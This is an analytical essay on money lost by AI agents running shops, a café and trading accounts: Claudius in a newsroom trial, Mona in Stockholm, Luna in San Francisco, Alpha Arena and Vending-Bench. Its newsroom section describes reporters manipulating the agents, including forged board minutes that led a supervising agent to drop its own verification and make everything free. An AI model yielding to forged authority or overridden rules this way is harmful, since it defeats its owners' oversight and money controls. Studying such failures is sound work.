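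The newsroom tested two versions. In the first, which ran for about a week, Claude Sonnet 3.7 worked alone and Stern had to approve its purchases. In the second, Claudius ran on Sonnet 4.5, answered to the supervising agent Seymour Cash, and could place orders of up to $80 without human approval.

At first only a handful of colleagues could talk to Claudius, and it was strict with them, refusing to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. After more than 140 messages with one of them, Claudius announced a two-hour event at which everything would be free. When another reporter told it that it was breaking a company rule that did not exist and demanded that it stop charging, it cut every price to zero.

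Around the same time, Claudius approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, all of which it gave away. By then it had lost more than $1,000, according to Stern, although the headline of her article puts the loss at "hundreds of dollars". The newsroom returned the PlayStation, and the refund may explain the difference. Based on the higher figure, Claudius lost roughly $140 a day, more than 20 times its average daily loss in Anthropic's office.

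The PlayStation should also have needed Stern's approval, if she was still applying the first version's rules. An owner with money at stake would presumably have said no. Stern had less reason to stop the agent because she was writing an article about what it would do. Her approval is therefore poor evidence about how well human checks work in a real business.

In the second version, Seymour Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected price cuts and special requests. Then a reporter produced forged company documents, including minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Seymour Cash's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius warned its supervisor that the minutes appeared to be fabricated, and Seymour Cash demanded confirmation from a real person. But after the two agents talked further, Seymour Cash accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything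 was free again.

I find this the most worrying part of the trial. The agents recognised the forgery and chose a sensible way to check it, but gave in anyway. Better cost information would not have helped, because nobody was confused about what the snacks cost.

Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius might have failed because its context window filled up, making it easier to lose track of its goals and rules. Claudius could have lost track of the plan to end discount codes in Anthropic's own office in the same way. Graham also said that the model in the trial had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic's customers use. Both points are plausible, but they come from the companies that built the shop, and neither company has published a test of them.

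### Losses that customers set out to cause

Anthropic had invited the journalists to try to break the shop. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, lists the AI as the main cause of the loss and classes the loss as unintentional. That is reasonable as a description of Claudius, which was not trying to lose money, but it leaves out the journalists, who were trying hard to make it do so.

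In my view, whether a loss is slow depends on the number and size of the individual losses, not on the customer's intention. A shop that loses a few dollars a day to shoplifters has a slow loss, even though the shoplifters mean to take things. Similarly, if customers talk an agent out of $2 at a time for a month, the loss is slow whether they were bargaining in good faith or lying.

By this standard, most of the newsroom's loss came from a few decisions rather than slow accumulation: making everything free, doing so again after the forged minutes, and buying things like the PlayStation. People then took the snacks one at a time, but Claudius did not make a separate decision about each one. The slow part was persuading Claudius, which took one reporter hours. The shop need not have lost anything during those hours, so someone watching only its accounts would have had no warning.

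These decisions were also implausible individually. A reviewer who saw an instruction to make everything free would have asked who sent it and phoned that person. By contrast, most reviewers would have approved a 10% discount for someone who promised to bring in customers.

Customers' intent matters for predicting what would happen elsewhere. Ordinary customers may ask for a discount and accept a refusal, but someone trying to beat the system will try another approach, and will ask for a PlayStation if the agent seems likely to agree. The newsroom's loss of $140 a day can't be used to predict what an agent would lose in a normal office, but it is useful evidence of how much a determined group can extract.

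Anthropic says its employees were not entirely typical customers and immediately tried to get Claudius to misbehave. Claudius refused their requests for harmful items. The employees also wanted the candy and the cubes, though, and many of their tactics, such as mentioning a colleague's discount, are ones any customer might try. Some of the $230 came from pranks and some from ordinary bargaining, and Anthropic's reports do not separate the two.

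## Repeated and forgotten orders in the Stockholm café and the San Francisco store

Claudius usually lost money because of customers' requests, but Mona, the agent that runs the café in Stockholm, wasted money without any such request. In its first weeks it ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for what the Associated Press describes as a tiny café. It also ordered canned tomatoes that none of the café's dishes use. On some days it bought far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

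Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, told AP that the likely cause was Mona's limited context window. Once an old order is no longer in that window, Petersson said, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

### How an agent orders the same thing twice

Suppose a barista writes on Monday that the café has 200 cup lids left. Mona orders 1,000, and the supplier confirms they will arrive on Friday. Over the next two days, Mona deals with the bakery, a permit application and dozens of Slack messages. This adds text to the context window, and the oldest text, including the record of Monday's order, drops out to make room.

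On Wednesday the barista mentions that only 100 lids are left. Nothing in the context window shows that more are on the way, so Mona orders another 1,000. Both deliveries arrive, and Mona learns about the surplus only if someone reports it or counts the stock.

A shopkeeper normally adds the stock on hand to the stock on order and reorders when the total is low. On Wednesday the total was 1,100 lids, but Mona had only an accurate count of the 100 on hand, not the number on order.

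The number of duplicate orders depends on how long deliveries take and how long the agent remembers its orders. If a delivery takes T hours and an order stays in the context window for M hours, an agent that keeps noticing the low stock will order about T/M times, rounded up, before the first delivery arrives. If delivery takes four days, an agent with a two-day memory orders twice, while one with a five-day memory orders once.

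A full context window explains why Mona did not see the first order, but not why it did not check for one before spending money. A search of the inbox would have found the supplier's confirmation.

### Evidence that the agents forgot

Petersson works for the company that built the café's software, so she is well placed to know, but AP quotes no log showing what was in Mona's context window when it placed a repeat order. The other evidence is indirect. Andon Labs' 2025 safety report described the same weakness in its vending machines, where agents gave customers wrong information about orders once the details no longer fit in the context window.

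Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco store, ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. Luna had apparently forgotten why it bought them. The store's founders said they were less impressed with Luna's memory than with its employee handbook. Luna ran on a Claude model and Mona, the Stockholm café's agent, on Google's Gemini, so the weakness does not seem limited to one company's models.

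Forgetting does not explain all of Mona's bad orders. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they told it the eggs would probably explode. Mona also remembered that fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, but chose a bad solution, ordering 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes both stories from Andon Labs' post about the café.

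According to the same post, Mona sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order after a mistake. Mona must still have known about the order, or found it again, so some of its bad orders were hasty rather than forgotten.

### Ten orders in 48 hours

Mona placed ten separate orders with a supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, which cost $106 in delivery fees, or an average of $10.60 per order. These figures are from PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which draws on a post Andon Labs published on 4 May. At the exchange rate PYMNTS uses, $106 is almost exactly 1,000 kronor, so the supplier may have charged a flat 100 kronor per delivery, or the total may be a rounded estimate. If the fee was flat, combining the orders into one would have saved nine fees, or about $95.

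A reviewer who saw a single order for cup lids with a $10.60 delivery charge would almost certainly approve it, and the tenth such order, seen alone, would look no worse. But a fair review would also consider whatever the agent, Mona, could have found with a quick search, and the supplier had presumably confirmed the earlier orders by email. A reviewer with those emails might still allow a second order, since anyone can leave something off a list. By the third or fourth, most would tell Mona to wait until the evening and order everything together.

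The fees are a small but clear example of how losses add up slowly. If they were equal, each made up 10% of the total, so refusing any one of them would have saved little. Together, they cost about 2% of the café's revenue in its first two weeks, which was roughly $4,659. At the same pace for a month, the fees would have come to about $1,590, or 16% of revenue. PYMNTS does not report that this pace continued.

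It is less clear that forgetting caused these orders. If all ten orders in the two days were repeats of the same one, Mona must have forgotten it about every five hours. HK01's *AI當咖啡店老闆狂虧本 因「健忘」重複下單 兩萬資金燒剩五千*, a Chinese-language report on the café, describes Mona forgetting purchases it had made only the day before, but forgetting once a day would not produce ten repeats in two days.

A simpler explanation is that Mona forgot nothing but failed to plan ahead, and ordered cups, lids, napkins, gloves and bin bags separately as the new café needed them. The orders might also have come from more than one agent. Fortune mentions the café's "lead agent", which suggests that others worked under it, and two agents could each order supplies without knowing about the other's purchases. A list of the items in the ten orders would help to distinguish these explanations, but PYMNTS does not include one.

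### Five missed deadlines

Over the same two weeks, Mona missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times and then had to place expensive emergency orders through a grocery delivery service. One of these arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off to receive it.

Each of the five emergency orders was probably the right decision by the time Mona made it. The café needed ingredients for the next morning, the wholesaler could no longer supply them, and paying extra for groceries was better than having nothing to sell. Mona's mistake was letting the deadline pass earlier. A reviewer checking each order would have approved all five and missed that mistake, because there was no order to check when the deadline passed.

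This is also a different kind of forgetting from the one Petersson described. Mona has to remember past orders to avoid duplicating them, but to meet a deadline it has to remember to act at a particular time. An agent that mostly acts when a message arrives may do nothing if no message comes. A daily reminder could fix this without a larger context window. Claudius could create reminders in the second phase of Project Vend, and Andon Labs had told Mona to ask for new tools if it needed them.

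PYMNTS doesn't give a price for the emergency groceries, which could have cost the café much more than the $106 in delivery fees. When Mona missed the bakery deadlines, the café also lost sandwich sales because it had no bread, and its accounts don't show those lost sales.

### Luna's candles

The best-known example from the San Francisco store is its candles. The New York Times reporter found them "in all shapes, sizes and smells" and wrote that Luna could not stop ordering them. Bloomberg's reporter wrote in Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* that Luna had ordered too many *types* of scented candle. Neither article gives the number of candles or their cost, and neither attributes to them any of the roughly $13,000 the store had lost by late April.

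Only one of the two descriptions suggests forgetting. An agent that orders the same lavender candle three times has probably lost track of its earlier orders, but one that orders lavender, then cedar, then fig may remember them all and have poor judgment about how many scents a shop needs.

Any one of these orders would be easy to approve. Andon Market's website lists candles, art prints, books and games among the store's goods, and candles suit the slow, homely style that Luna chose. They also keep well, so a surplus could still sell later.

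Luna wrote that it had access to the store's inventory and sales data, so it could have checked how many candles it had. But if the system counts each scent as a separate product, a new scent would always show zero in stock, even in a shop full of candles. To see the surplus, Luna would have had to check the total for all candles. This is a guess about the system, but it would explain how an agent with full stock records could keep buying more candles.

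The founders' view of Luna's ordering seems mixed. They told Bloomberg that Luna was pretty decent at managing inventory, but KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, based on interviews with the store's operators, lists large unnecessary orders among Luna's mistakes. Luna may have handled routine restocking well but chosen new products badly.

### Which orders a reviewer would have refused

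The table shows what a reviewer would probably do after seeing only the order, and what the same reviewer would do after checking the shop's records and equipment.

| Order | Seen alone | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Ten orders to one supplier in 48 hours | Approve each one | Refuse most of them |
| Emergency groceries after a missed deadline | Approve | Approve |
| 6,000 napkins, 3,000 gloves | Approve | Approve once, refuse a repeat |
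| 1,000 toilet-seat covers for staff | Approve | Approve |
| Another type of scented candle | Approve | Refuse once there are plenty |
| 120 eggs | Approve | Refuse, because the café has no stove |
| Four first-aid kits | Ask why | Refuse |
| 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches | Refuse | Refuse |

Only the orders for tomatoes and perhaps first-aid kits looked wrong at first glance. Although the eggs are Mona's most famous mistake, 120 eggs is a normal order for a café. Someone approving purchases from an office in another city could easily have let it through, though anyone in the kitchen would have stopped it.

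Buying 6,000 napkins is more defensible than it sounds, because napkins do not spoil and 50 customers a day taking two each would use them up in 60 days. The purchase becomes a loss only if the customers don't come. By November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to Tuutti, and at that rate the napkins would last at least 300 days. None of the accounts makes clear whether Mona bought them in one order or several.

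The obviously wrong orders probably cost little, since canned tomatoes and first-aid kits are fairly cheap. Kommersant's *ИИ-агенты пробуют себя в бизнесе*, a Russian report on the café, attributes its losses mainly to poor purchasing and to unjustified discounts and credit for customers. This may overstate the role of purchasing, since AP reported in May that much of the café's original budget had gone on one-time setup costs, and the only published cost for these ordering mistakes is the $106 in delivery fees.

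### The baristas' shelf

The café's staff were the first to notice much of the surplus. Barista Kajetan Grzelczak told reporters that ordering was not Mona's strong point, and that he had made a "wall of shame" of its unnecessary purchases. Customers could see this shelf, so they may have known more about the surplus than Mona did. Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona* lists 10 litres of oil, 15 kg of canned tomatoes and 9 litres of coconut milk among the items. Andon Labs, which calls the shelf the "Hall of Shame", gives the weight of the tomatoes as 22.5 kg.

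Grzelczak could judge these purchases quickly because he makes the food. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports his complaint that he could not use the items for anything Mona had put on the menu. Mona cannot see the storeroom and depends on what people write to it. It was in frequent contact with the baristas on Slack, often outside working hours, so it could have asked whether they could use 120 eggs before buying them.

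However, the shelf is a poor measure of the café's losses. It displays bulky or funny items, but it can't show delivery fees or the effects of missed orders. The staff also noticed the surplus only when it arrived, and by then Mona had usually committed the money.

*Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that when Grzelczak pointed out that ready-made sandwiches went bad before anyone bought them, Mona agreed to stop having them made in advance. This saved food from then on. No report describes a similar exchange that stopped Mona from over-ordering supplies.

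Suppliers were affected too, since they had to deal with Mona's emergency emails. Willison objects that they never agreed to take part in the experiment, and argues that a person should check an agent's outgoing messages when they affect other people. This check might have prevented the tomato order, but it would have been less effective against the ten small orders unless the person checking also saw the earlier ones.

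### From too much food to almost none

By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two ran the café. Mona now asked the staff how much they had of everything, down to the box, roughly the check that would have prevented the earlier surplus. But Mona hadn't ordered any cinnamon buns when the Nextgov/FCW reporter asked for one, and most of the menu was unavailable. Mona had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and had scheduled a 5 a.m. Sunday delivery although the driver had no key or door code.

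The new model may have been more cautious. The café was also running out of money, and Kommersant writes that Mona noticed the low balance and stopped spending and restocking, which halted sales. Because the model and the balance changed over the same period, it's hard to say which made Mona buy less, but in either case careful stock checks did not lead to a sensible order.

The shortage lasted into November. That month, barista Rubel Ali said that Mona had stopped ordering all pastries and fresh food in the summer because unsold items were going to waste, according to Kenh14's Vietnamese report *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). The only food left was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Ali said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left.

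A café that never throws anything away is probably ordering too little. Suppose a bun costs 15 kronor and sells for 40. The café earns 25 kronor if it sells the bun and loses 15 if it does not, so one more bun is worth ordering whenever the chance of selling it is above 15/40, or 37.5%. A café that followed this rule would regularly throw buns away and still make more money than if it ordered fewer.

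Delivery fees may have made Mona's decision reasonable for the number of customers the café had by November. If a bakery charged 100 kronor per delivery, the café would have to sell four buns a day just to cover the fee, and it had fewer than ten purchases a day. But some earlier customers had presumably stopped coming because there was nothing to eat.

Mona's records would make the decision look better than it was, because the accounts can include the cost of a discarded bun but not a family that leaves without buying anything. Customers were supposed to be able to give Mona feedback through a wall telephone, but Kenh14 reports that it only repeated the opening hours.

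## Costs of staying open and of every action taken

Andon Market owes its landlord $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day, even when Luna makes no mistakes. Claudius sold metal cubes below cost, but Luna's tungsten cubes cost the store $162 each and sell for $225. At $63 profit per cube, the store would have to sell about 120 a month to cover the rent. The prices come from Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, in which Luna also said it was aiming for an average gross margin in the mid-30s.

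At a margin of 35%, the store needs $714 of sales a day to cover the rent alone. If it sells $400 of goods, it earns $140 and loses $110 after rent. It could lose that much every day of the year without placing a bad order or giving a careless discount.

Luna put the break-even point at about $500 a day, according to bzh.life, a Ukrainian site relaying a Bloomberg report. This makes sense if it means gross profit, because Observer reports that Luna estimated the store's operating costs at roughly $14,300 a month, or $477 a day. It would be far too low as a sales target, since $500 of sales at a 35% margin leaves $175, which is less than the rent. An agent that confused the two would wrongly think the store was close to breaking even. Luna told KTVU in April that it could turn a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely.

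### What came out of Luna's $100,000

NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store* put the store's loss at $13,000 in late April. Sources also gave $13,000 as the amount Luna had spent on running the store, which may not all have been a loss. By September, $60,000 was left, according to an SFGate reporter whose account of a visit Slashdot quotes.

The store's balance fell by $40,000 over five months, and rent for that period came to $37,500. The store also had other bills and some revenue. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade report, puts revenue over the five months at about $20,000. If that money went into the same balance, the store spent about $60,000 in total, and rent made up less than two-thirds of it.

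Rent would account for $37,500 of this, and at a 35% margin the goods sold would have cost about $13,000. That leaves $9,500 for painters, shelves, unsold stock and wages. The opening hours on Andon Market's website add up to 56 a week, or about 1,200 over five months. Even if the whole $9,500 had gone to one clerk, the pay would have been less than $8 an hour, far below California's minimum wage. The balance therefore can't have covered both the full rent and the full wages.

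Wages are probably the part left out, because Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. The pace of the losses also fits this. From late April to mid-September the balance fell by about $27,000, or about $6,000 a month. Sales of $4,000 a month at a 35% margin would earn $1,400, leaving a monthly loss of $6,100 after rent.

The match could be a coincidence, since the margin is Luna's target and not a measured result. KTVU lists the lease and the $100,000 separately among the things the owners gave Luna, so Andon Labs might pay the rent itself. In that case, the balance would have room for the wages. Andon Labs could settle the question by publishing the account's transactions.

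The model's own running cost is almost certainly outside the balance. etailment puts it at about $20,000 and reports that Andon Labs has to pay it to Anthropic. (SFGate's reporter wrote that revenue was "lagging far behind" this cost, while etailment's rounded figures make the two equal.)

The table estimates what the store would have lost if it had paid for everything. It assumes one clerk at $20 an hour during opening hours and leaves out the cost of fitting out the premises.

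| Five months at Andon Market | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rent | $37,500 |
| Wages for one clerk at a time | about $24,000 |
| Model usage | about $20,000 |
| Gross profit on $20,000 of sales | about $7,000 |
| Shortfall | about $74,500 |

The shortfall is almost twice the fall in Luna's balance. The wage and the margin are guesses, but changing either guess would not bring the store near break-even.

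Luna's known mistakes look small by comparison. NDTV reports that Luna once failed to schedule any staff, which left the store closed for three days. At $4,000 of sales a month, the closure would have lost about $400 in sales and $140 in gross profit. Even at the $8,000 a month that Luna once estimated, the lost gross profit would have been $280, a little more than one day's rent.

### The café's deposit and its missing customers

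By the time AP reported on it in May, the Stockholm café had more than $5,700 in sales and less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Setup costs used up much of the budget. They may have included a $13,000 deposit, since PYMNTS mentions the deadline for one among the first tasks that Mona found in the lease. If Mona paid the deposit from that budget, it accounts for most of the roughly $16,000 drop. Landlords normally return deposits when tenants leave, so that part of the drop would not be a loss.

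Two deals made up about 27% of the café's revenue in the first two weeks. The customer who wanted to give away 300 coffees paid $952, PYMNTS reports, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Without these deals, the café was selling around $240 a day.

In June, a screen on the café's wall showed that its starting stake of 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) had shrunk to 18,486 since 15 March, according to Nextgov/FCW. That loss of nearly 94% includes a month before the café opened, when it had setup costs but no customers. The starting stake is also larger than the one AP reported. Andon Labs may have added money, or the two counts may start from different points.

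The balance fell by another 715 kronor before lunch on the day of the visit. If the café had lost that much every day, its remaining money would have run out in 26 days. It was still open in November, so either its losses shrank sharply or Andon Labs added money or paid some of the bills. Most independent cafés would probably have had to close that summer.

Tuutti reports that on many of the November days with fewer than ten purchases, Mona's token costs matched or exceeded the day's revenue. A token is a piece of text, usually shorter than a word, and AI companies charge for each one a model reads or writes. Nine purchases at an assumed $5 each would bring in $45. If Mona's tokens cost that much, nothing is left to pay for beans, the barista or rent.

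### Paying for each step

Unlike rent, the model bill grows with what the agent does, as do delivery fees like those Mona ran up with its ten small orders. If an agent takes N actions, each worth b on average and costing c, the result is N × (b − c). Taking more actions improves the result if b is larger than c and worsens it if c is larger.

Each action can be very cheap. Suppose an agent reads 50,000 tokens of instructions, notes and messages in each working cycle, at $3 per million tokens. A cycle then costs 15 cents, but an agent that runs one every two minutes, day and night, spends $108 a day. These prices are invented, but the total is not far from Luna's actual bill, which averaged about $133 a day over five months.

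Luna told Sherwood News it had spent a night matching deliveries to its stock records, analysing sales, drafting social media posts and planning the following week. Each task sounds sensible, but a store that earns less than $50 a day in gross profit may not have $133 worth of useful work to do, and analysing the same sales figures for the tenth time adds very little.

The model bill is harder to cut when an agent forgets its past orders. Searching its inbox before every purchase keeps the agent from buying cup lids twice, but each search adds to the bill. A larger context window also adds to it, because the model usually has to process the longer history again at every step. Either method saves money only if it prevents losses larger than the increase in the bill.

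Luna's bill of $4,000 a month is probably less than a full-time manager would cost in San Francisco, so it might be reasonable in a busier store. Andon Labs also deliberately adds to the bill through the way customers pay. Sources reports that they have to phone Luna to complete a purchase because the company wants people to experience an AI checkout, though this isn't technically necessary. Even buying a can of soda therefore requires a conversation with a model, and SFGate's reporter had to explain that Olipop, a soda brand, was not a lollipop.

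Larger companies have had the same problem. *AI token prices fell 98% but enterprise bills tripled* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uber, Microsoft and Priceline have all struggled with rising token bills. If the two figures in the headline cover the same companies and period, those companies were using about 150 times as many tokens as before. The much lower price per token may be one reason nobody asked whether a particular use was worth it.

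### Alpha Arena

The shops' results don't isolate the effect of these costs, because they also include rent and wages. Alpha Arena, a trading contest, had no rent or wages. Nof1, an AI research lab, ran it in the autumn of 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* says the aim was to find out whether a language model could trade systematically with minimal guidance. Six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. They saw only numerical market data, and no human intervened.

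According to AI World, all six AI models had identical prompts and the same aim, to get the best return for the risk they took. The first season ran from 18 October to 3 November. The table uses the final balances from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +4.9% |
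| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −45.6% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −57.9% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −58.7% |

In Alpha Arena, the models together turned $60,000 into $42,298. They had no running costs, so the losses came from their trades. A model that never traded would have kept its $10,000 and finished third. Luna could not avoid losses by doing nothing, because its store would still have owed rent.

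Trading fees are one way the models could have lost money. Hyperliquid is an exchange for derivatives, contracts that let a trader bet on a much larger amount than the money in the account. It charges its fee on the larger amount. Suppose the fee is 0.05% when a position opens and the same when it closes, and a model always bets ten times its balance. On a $10,000 account, each completed trade then costs about $100 in fees, or 1% of the account.

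If that model's bets broke even before fees, it would have about $4,130 left after 88 trades, almost exactly where GPT-5 finished. That is only five or six trades a day, with each fee taking about 1% of the balance. A single bet of the same size would lose as much if the price moved 5.9% the wrong way. The final balance would be the same whether the money was lost gradually to fees or all at once on one bet.

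AI World reports that every trade in the contest is publicly traceable, so anyone can add up each model's fees, compare them with its gains and losses on prices, and rank the trades by size. No outsider can do this for Andon Market or the café. Fees are also easier to add up than discounts because they appear as separate charges.

The contest is weaker evidence about which model trades best. Six accounts traded in one market for 17 days, and anyone who bets ten times their money can end up far ahead or far behind by luck. DataFunTalk's *Can LLMs Trade Crypto Profitably?* also describes the models as sensitive to prompt wording, so a different prompt might have changed the ranking.

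Nof1 followed it with season 1.5, which ended in early December 2025 and consisted of four separate competitions using US shares instead of cryptocurrencies. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) quotes Nof1's founder as saying that Grok 4.20, which had competed anonymously, gained 12% on average and made money in all four. GPT-5.1 came second and Gemini 3 third.

A profit in all four competitions is somewhat better evidence of skill than one good fortnight, but all four ran during roughly the same two weeks, so a general rise in share prices could have helped in each. OpenAI's and Google's entries placed higher than in the first season, but both the models and the market had changed.

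### The lease or the agent

It is harder to tell whether Luna or the people who set up the store caused the store's deficit. The founders signed the lease before Luna had sold anything, and they expected no profit within three months. Observer reports that they are testing what the agent can handle rather than pursuing retail margins. SFGate's reporter thought the experiment was set up too badly to produce proper results. Artem Yatsenko, a Ukrainian restaurateur, made a similar complaint about the café, arguing that Mona isn't stupid but that its owners told it to run a café without giving it a proper framework.

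The arithmetic partly supports them. At a 35% margin, the San Francisco store needs about $21,400 of sales a month to cover its rent, more than five times its current sales. Adding a clerk at $20 an hour raises this to around $35,000, almost nine times current sales. Better prices and fewer scented candles would probably not close that gap.

But high rent does not prove that the store was bound to fail. Landlords can charge $7,500 a month because other tenants expect to earn enough to pay it, and SFGate describes the location as good for foot traffic. Still, its reporter found the store empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. An *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted by Slashdot says two people came in during the first hour of a clerk's shift, and both took free pins and stickers but bought nothing.

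Luna chose what those visitors saw. It also priced Richard Rhodes' *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* at $48, according to etailment, although the book normally sells for $25. A higher price increases the margin on each sale, but the store earns nothing if customers order the book online instead. In Stockholm, Mona's decision to stop ordering fresh food drove lunch customers away, so Mona was at least partly responsible for the café's low number of purchases in November.

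Opening hours may be the best argument against the agent. Over five months, the San Francisco store sold about $16.50 of goods per opening hour, which earns less than $6 at a 35% margin. A clerk at $20 an hour costs more than three times as much. If Luna had opened only at the busiest times, it could have kept most of the sales and saved much of the wages. But if a reviewer were asked each day whether the store should open as usual tomorrow, they would say yes every time. A persistent loss can therefore also result from many decisions that each seem reasonable.

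How much control Luna had over the hours is unclear. Sources lists the hours among the matters Andon Labs handed over, but Luna told Sherwood News that it takes changes in store hours to its board. Shorter shifts might also have saved nothing at first, because of the guaranteed pay. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs staff still approve significant purchases, so they share some responsibility for the stock.

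In its post about running the store, Luna wrote, "If this store fails, it's my failure", but a model can write that whatever caused the loss. Luna's account of the bottled water is more useful because it describes a particular cost. Luna told Sherwood News that it had kept reordering water for the store without asking whether it was needed, until Leah Stamm of Andon Labs objected. It then cancelled the recurring order and offered free tap water. If this account is accurate, part of what looked like a regular cost was a small mistake Luna kept repeating.

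Which costs count as regular depends on the period. Luna could reduce its model usage within a day and its opening hours within a few weeks, but the rent will stay the same until the lease ends or Andon Labs finds another tenant. Luna mentioned possibly renting out the back of the store to an embroidery business, which would cover part of the rent. Based on the available figures, the lease explains why a loss was likely in the first months, but Luna bears more of the blame the longer the store keeps the same hours and unwanted stock.

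### A shop without an agent

The most direct test would be to have a person run a similar store with the same rent, the same $100,000 and the same limits on spending. If that person lost $35,000 in five months, only about $5,000 of Luna's $40,000 loss could reasonably be blamed on Luna, but if the person broke even, almost all of it could. Andon Labs has measured a person's performance in its simulated vending business, but nobody has published such a comparison for the physical shops.

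A single pair of stores would not be enough, because one might have a better location or happen to choose better products. The human-run store would also not get the customers who came to see an AI. Andon Market's website advertises its appearance on the front page of the New York Times, publicity that most new gift shops don't get. The extra customers would make Luna look better than it is, unless the comparison left out the first few months or the human-run store had some attraction of its own.

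So far, claims about what a person would do have come mostly from Lukas Petersson. He said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner against an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). He is probably right, since Luna had lost track of its own attendance policy. Andon Labs later replayed the dismissal with seven leading AI models, and it could give the same messages and shift records to experienced shop managers. That would be much cheaper than opening another store, but it would compare the managers' and models' decisions, not their profits.

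Fortune reports that Petersson has also suggested that large companies build a "shadow copy" of themselves and let an AI run it in parallel. Andon Labs could do the reverse and have a person decide each week what Andon Market should order, charge and spend, without carrying out the decisions. The difference in costs would be easy to calculate, but the difference in sales would be hard to calculate because nobody can know how many customers would have bought the book at $25.

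Replacing Luna with a simple rule for a few months would avoid this problem. The rule might restock whatever had sold, set every price for a 35% margin, and open only on the four busiest days. Empire's *AI trades on Hyperliquid* describes the equivalent in Alpha Arena, buying and holding bitcoin. A rule needs hardly any model usage, so to pay for itself Luna would have to earn about $4,000 a month more in gross profit than the rule, which is as much as the store's entire monthly sales.

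## Gradual decline and sudden breakdown in simulated vending businesses

Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, provides the best available evidence on how an agent's losses build up, because Andon Labs runs each model several times and logs every message.

### How the first version worked

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a paper by the company's founders, describes the original rules. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine with 12 slots. It finds wholesalers through a search engine and orders from them by email. A language model writes their replies, using real information about each wholesaler.

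Goods reach the agent's storage a few days after it orders them. The agent then has to tell a sub-agent, which stands in for a human worker, to stock the machine. The sub-agent also sets prices and collects the cash. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time.

For each product, OpenAI's GPT-4o sets a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to price. To calculate demand, the simulation multiplies base sales by factors for price, weekday, month and weather. It also raises sales for variety, cuts them by up to half if the machine offers too many products, and adds random noise.

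Suppose a can of soda costs the shop $1 and sells 10 a day at its reference price of $2. Each 1% increase from that price lowers sales by 1.5%, and each 1% cut raises them by the same amount. At $2, the machine makes $10 a day before the fee. At $1.50 it sells about 14 cans but makes only $7, and at $2.50 it sells about 6 and makes $9.

A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. (The second version introduced the limit of one simulated year.) Each model had five runs. The context window held 30,000 tokens, and the agent could keep notes outside it.

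The score was net worth, which counted cash, money still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task took the agent's place for five hours, using a chat window and the same tools.

### Results from February 2025

AI companies have since replaced all of these models, but the results are still useful because Backlund and Petersson report the worst run as well as the average.

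| Manager | Average final net worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Average day sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67, the end of the run |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 15 |
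| Claude Haiku 3.5 | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 104 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 | 25 |

Four of the nine models lost money on average, and every model's worst run ended below the starting $500. Even Sonnet, the best of them, increased its net worth in only three runs out of five. (Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical, which suggests that only one of its runs counted.)

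The paper also reports that every model went bankrupt in some runs, yet no run finished with a net worth below $157. Both can be true because an agent can run out of cash while it still owns unsold drinks.

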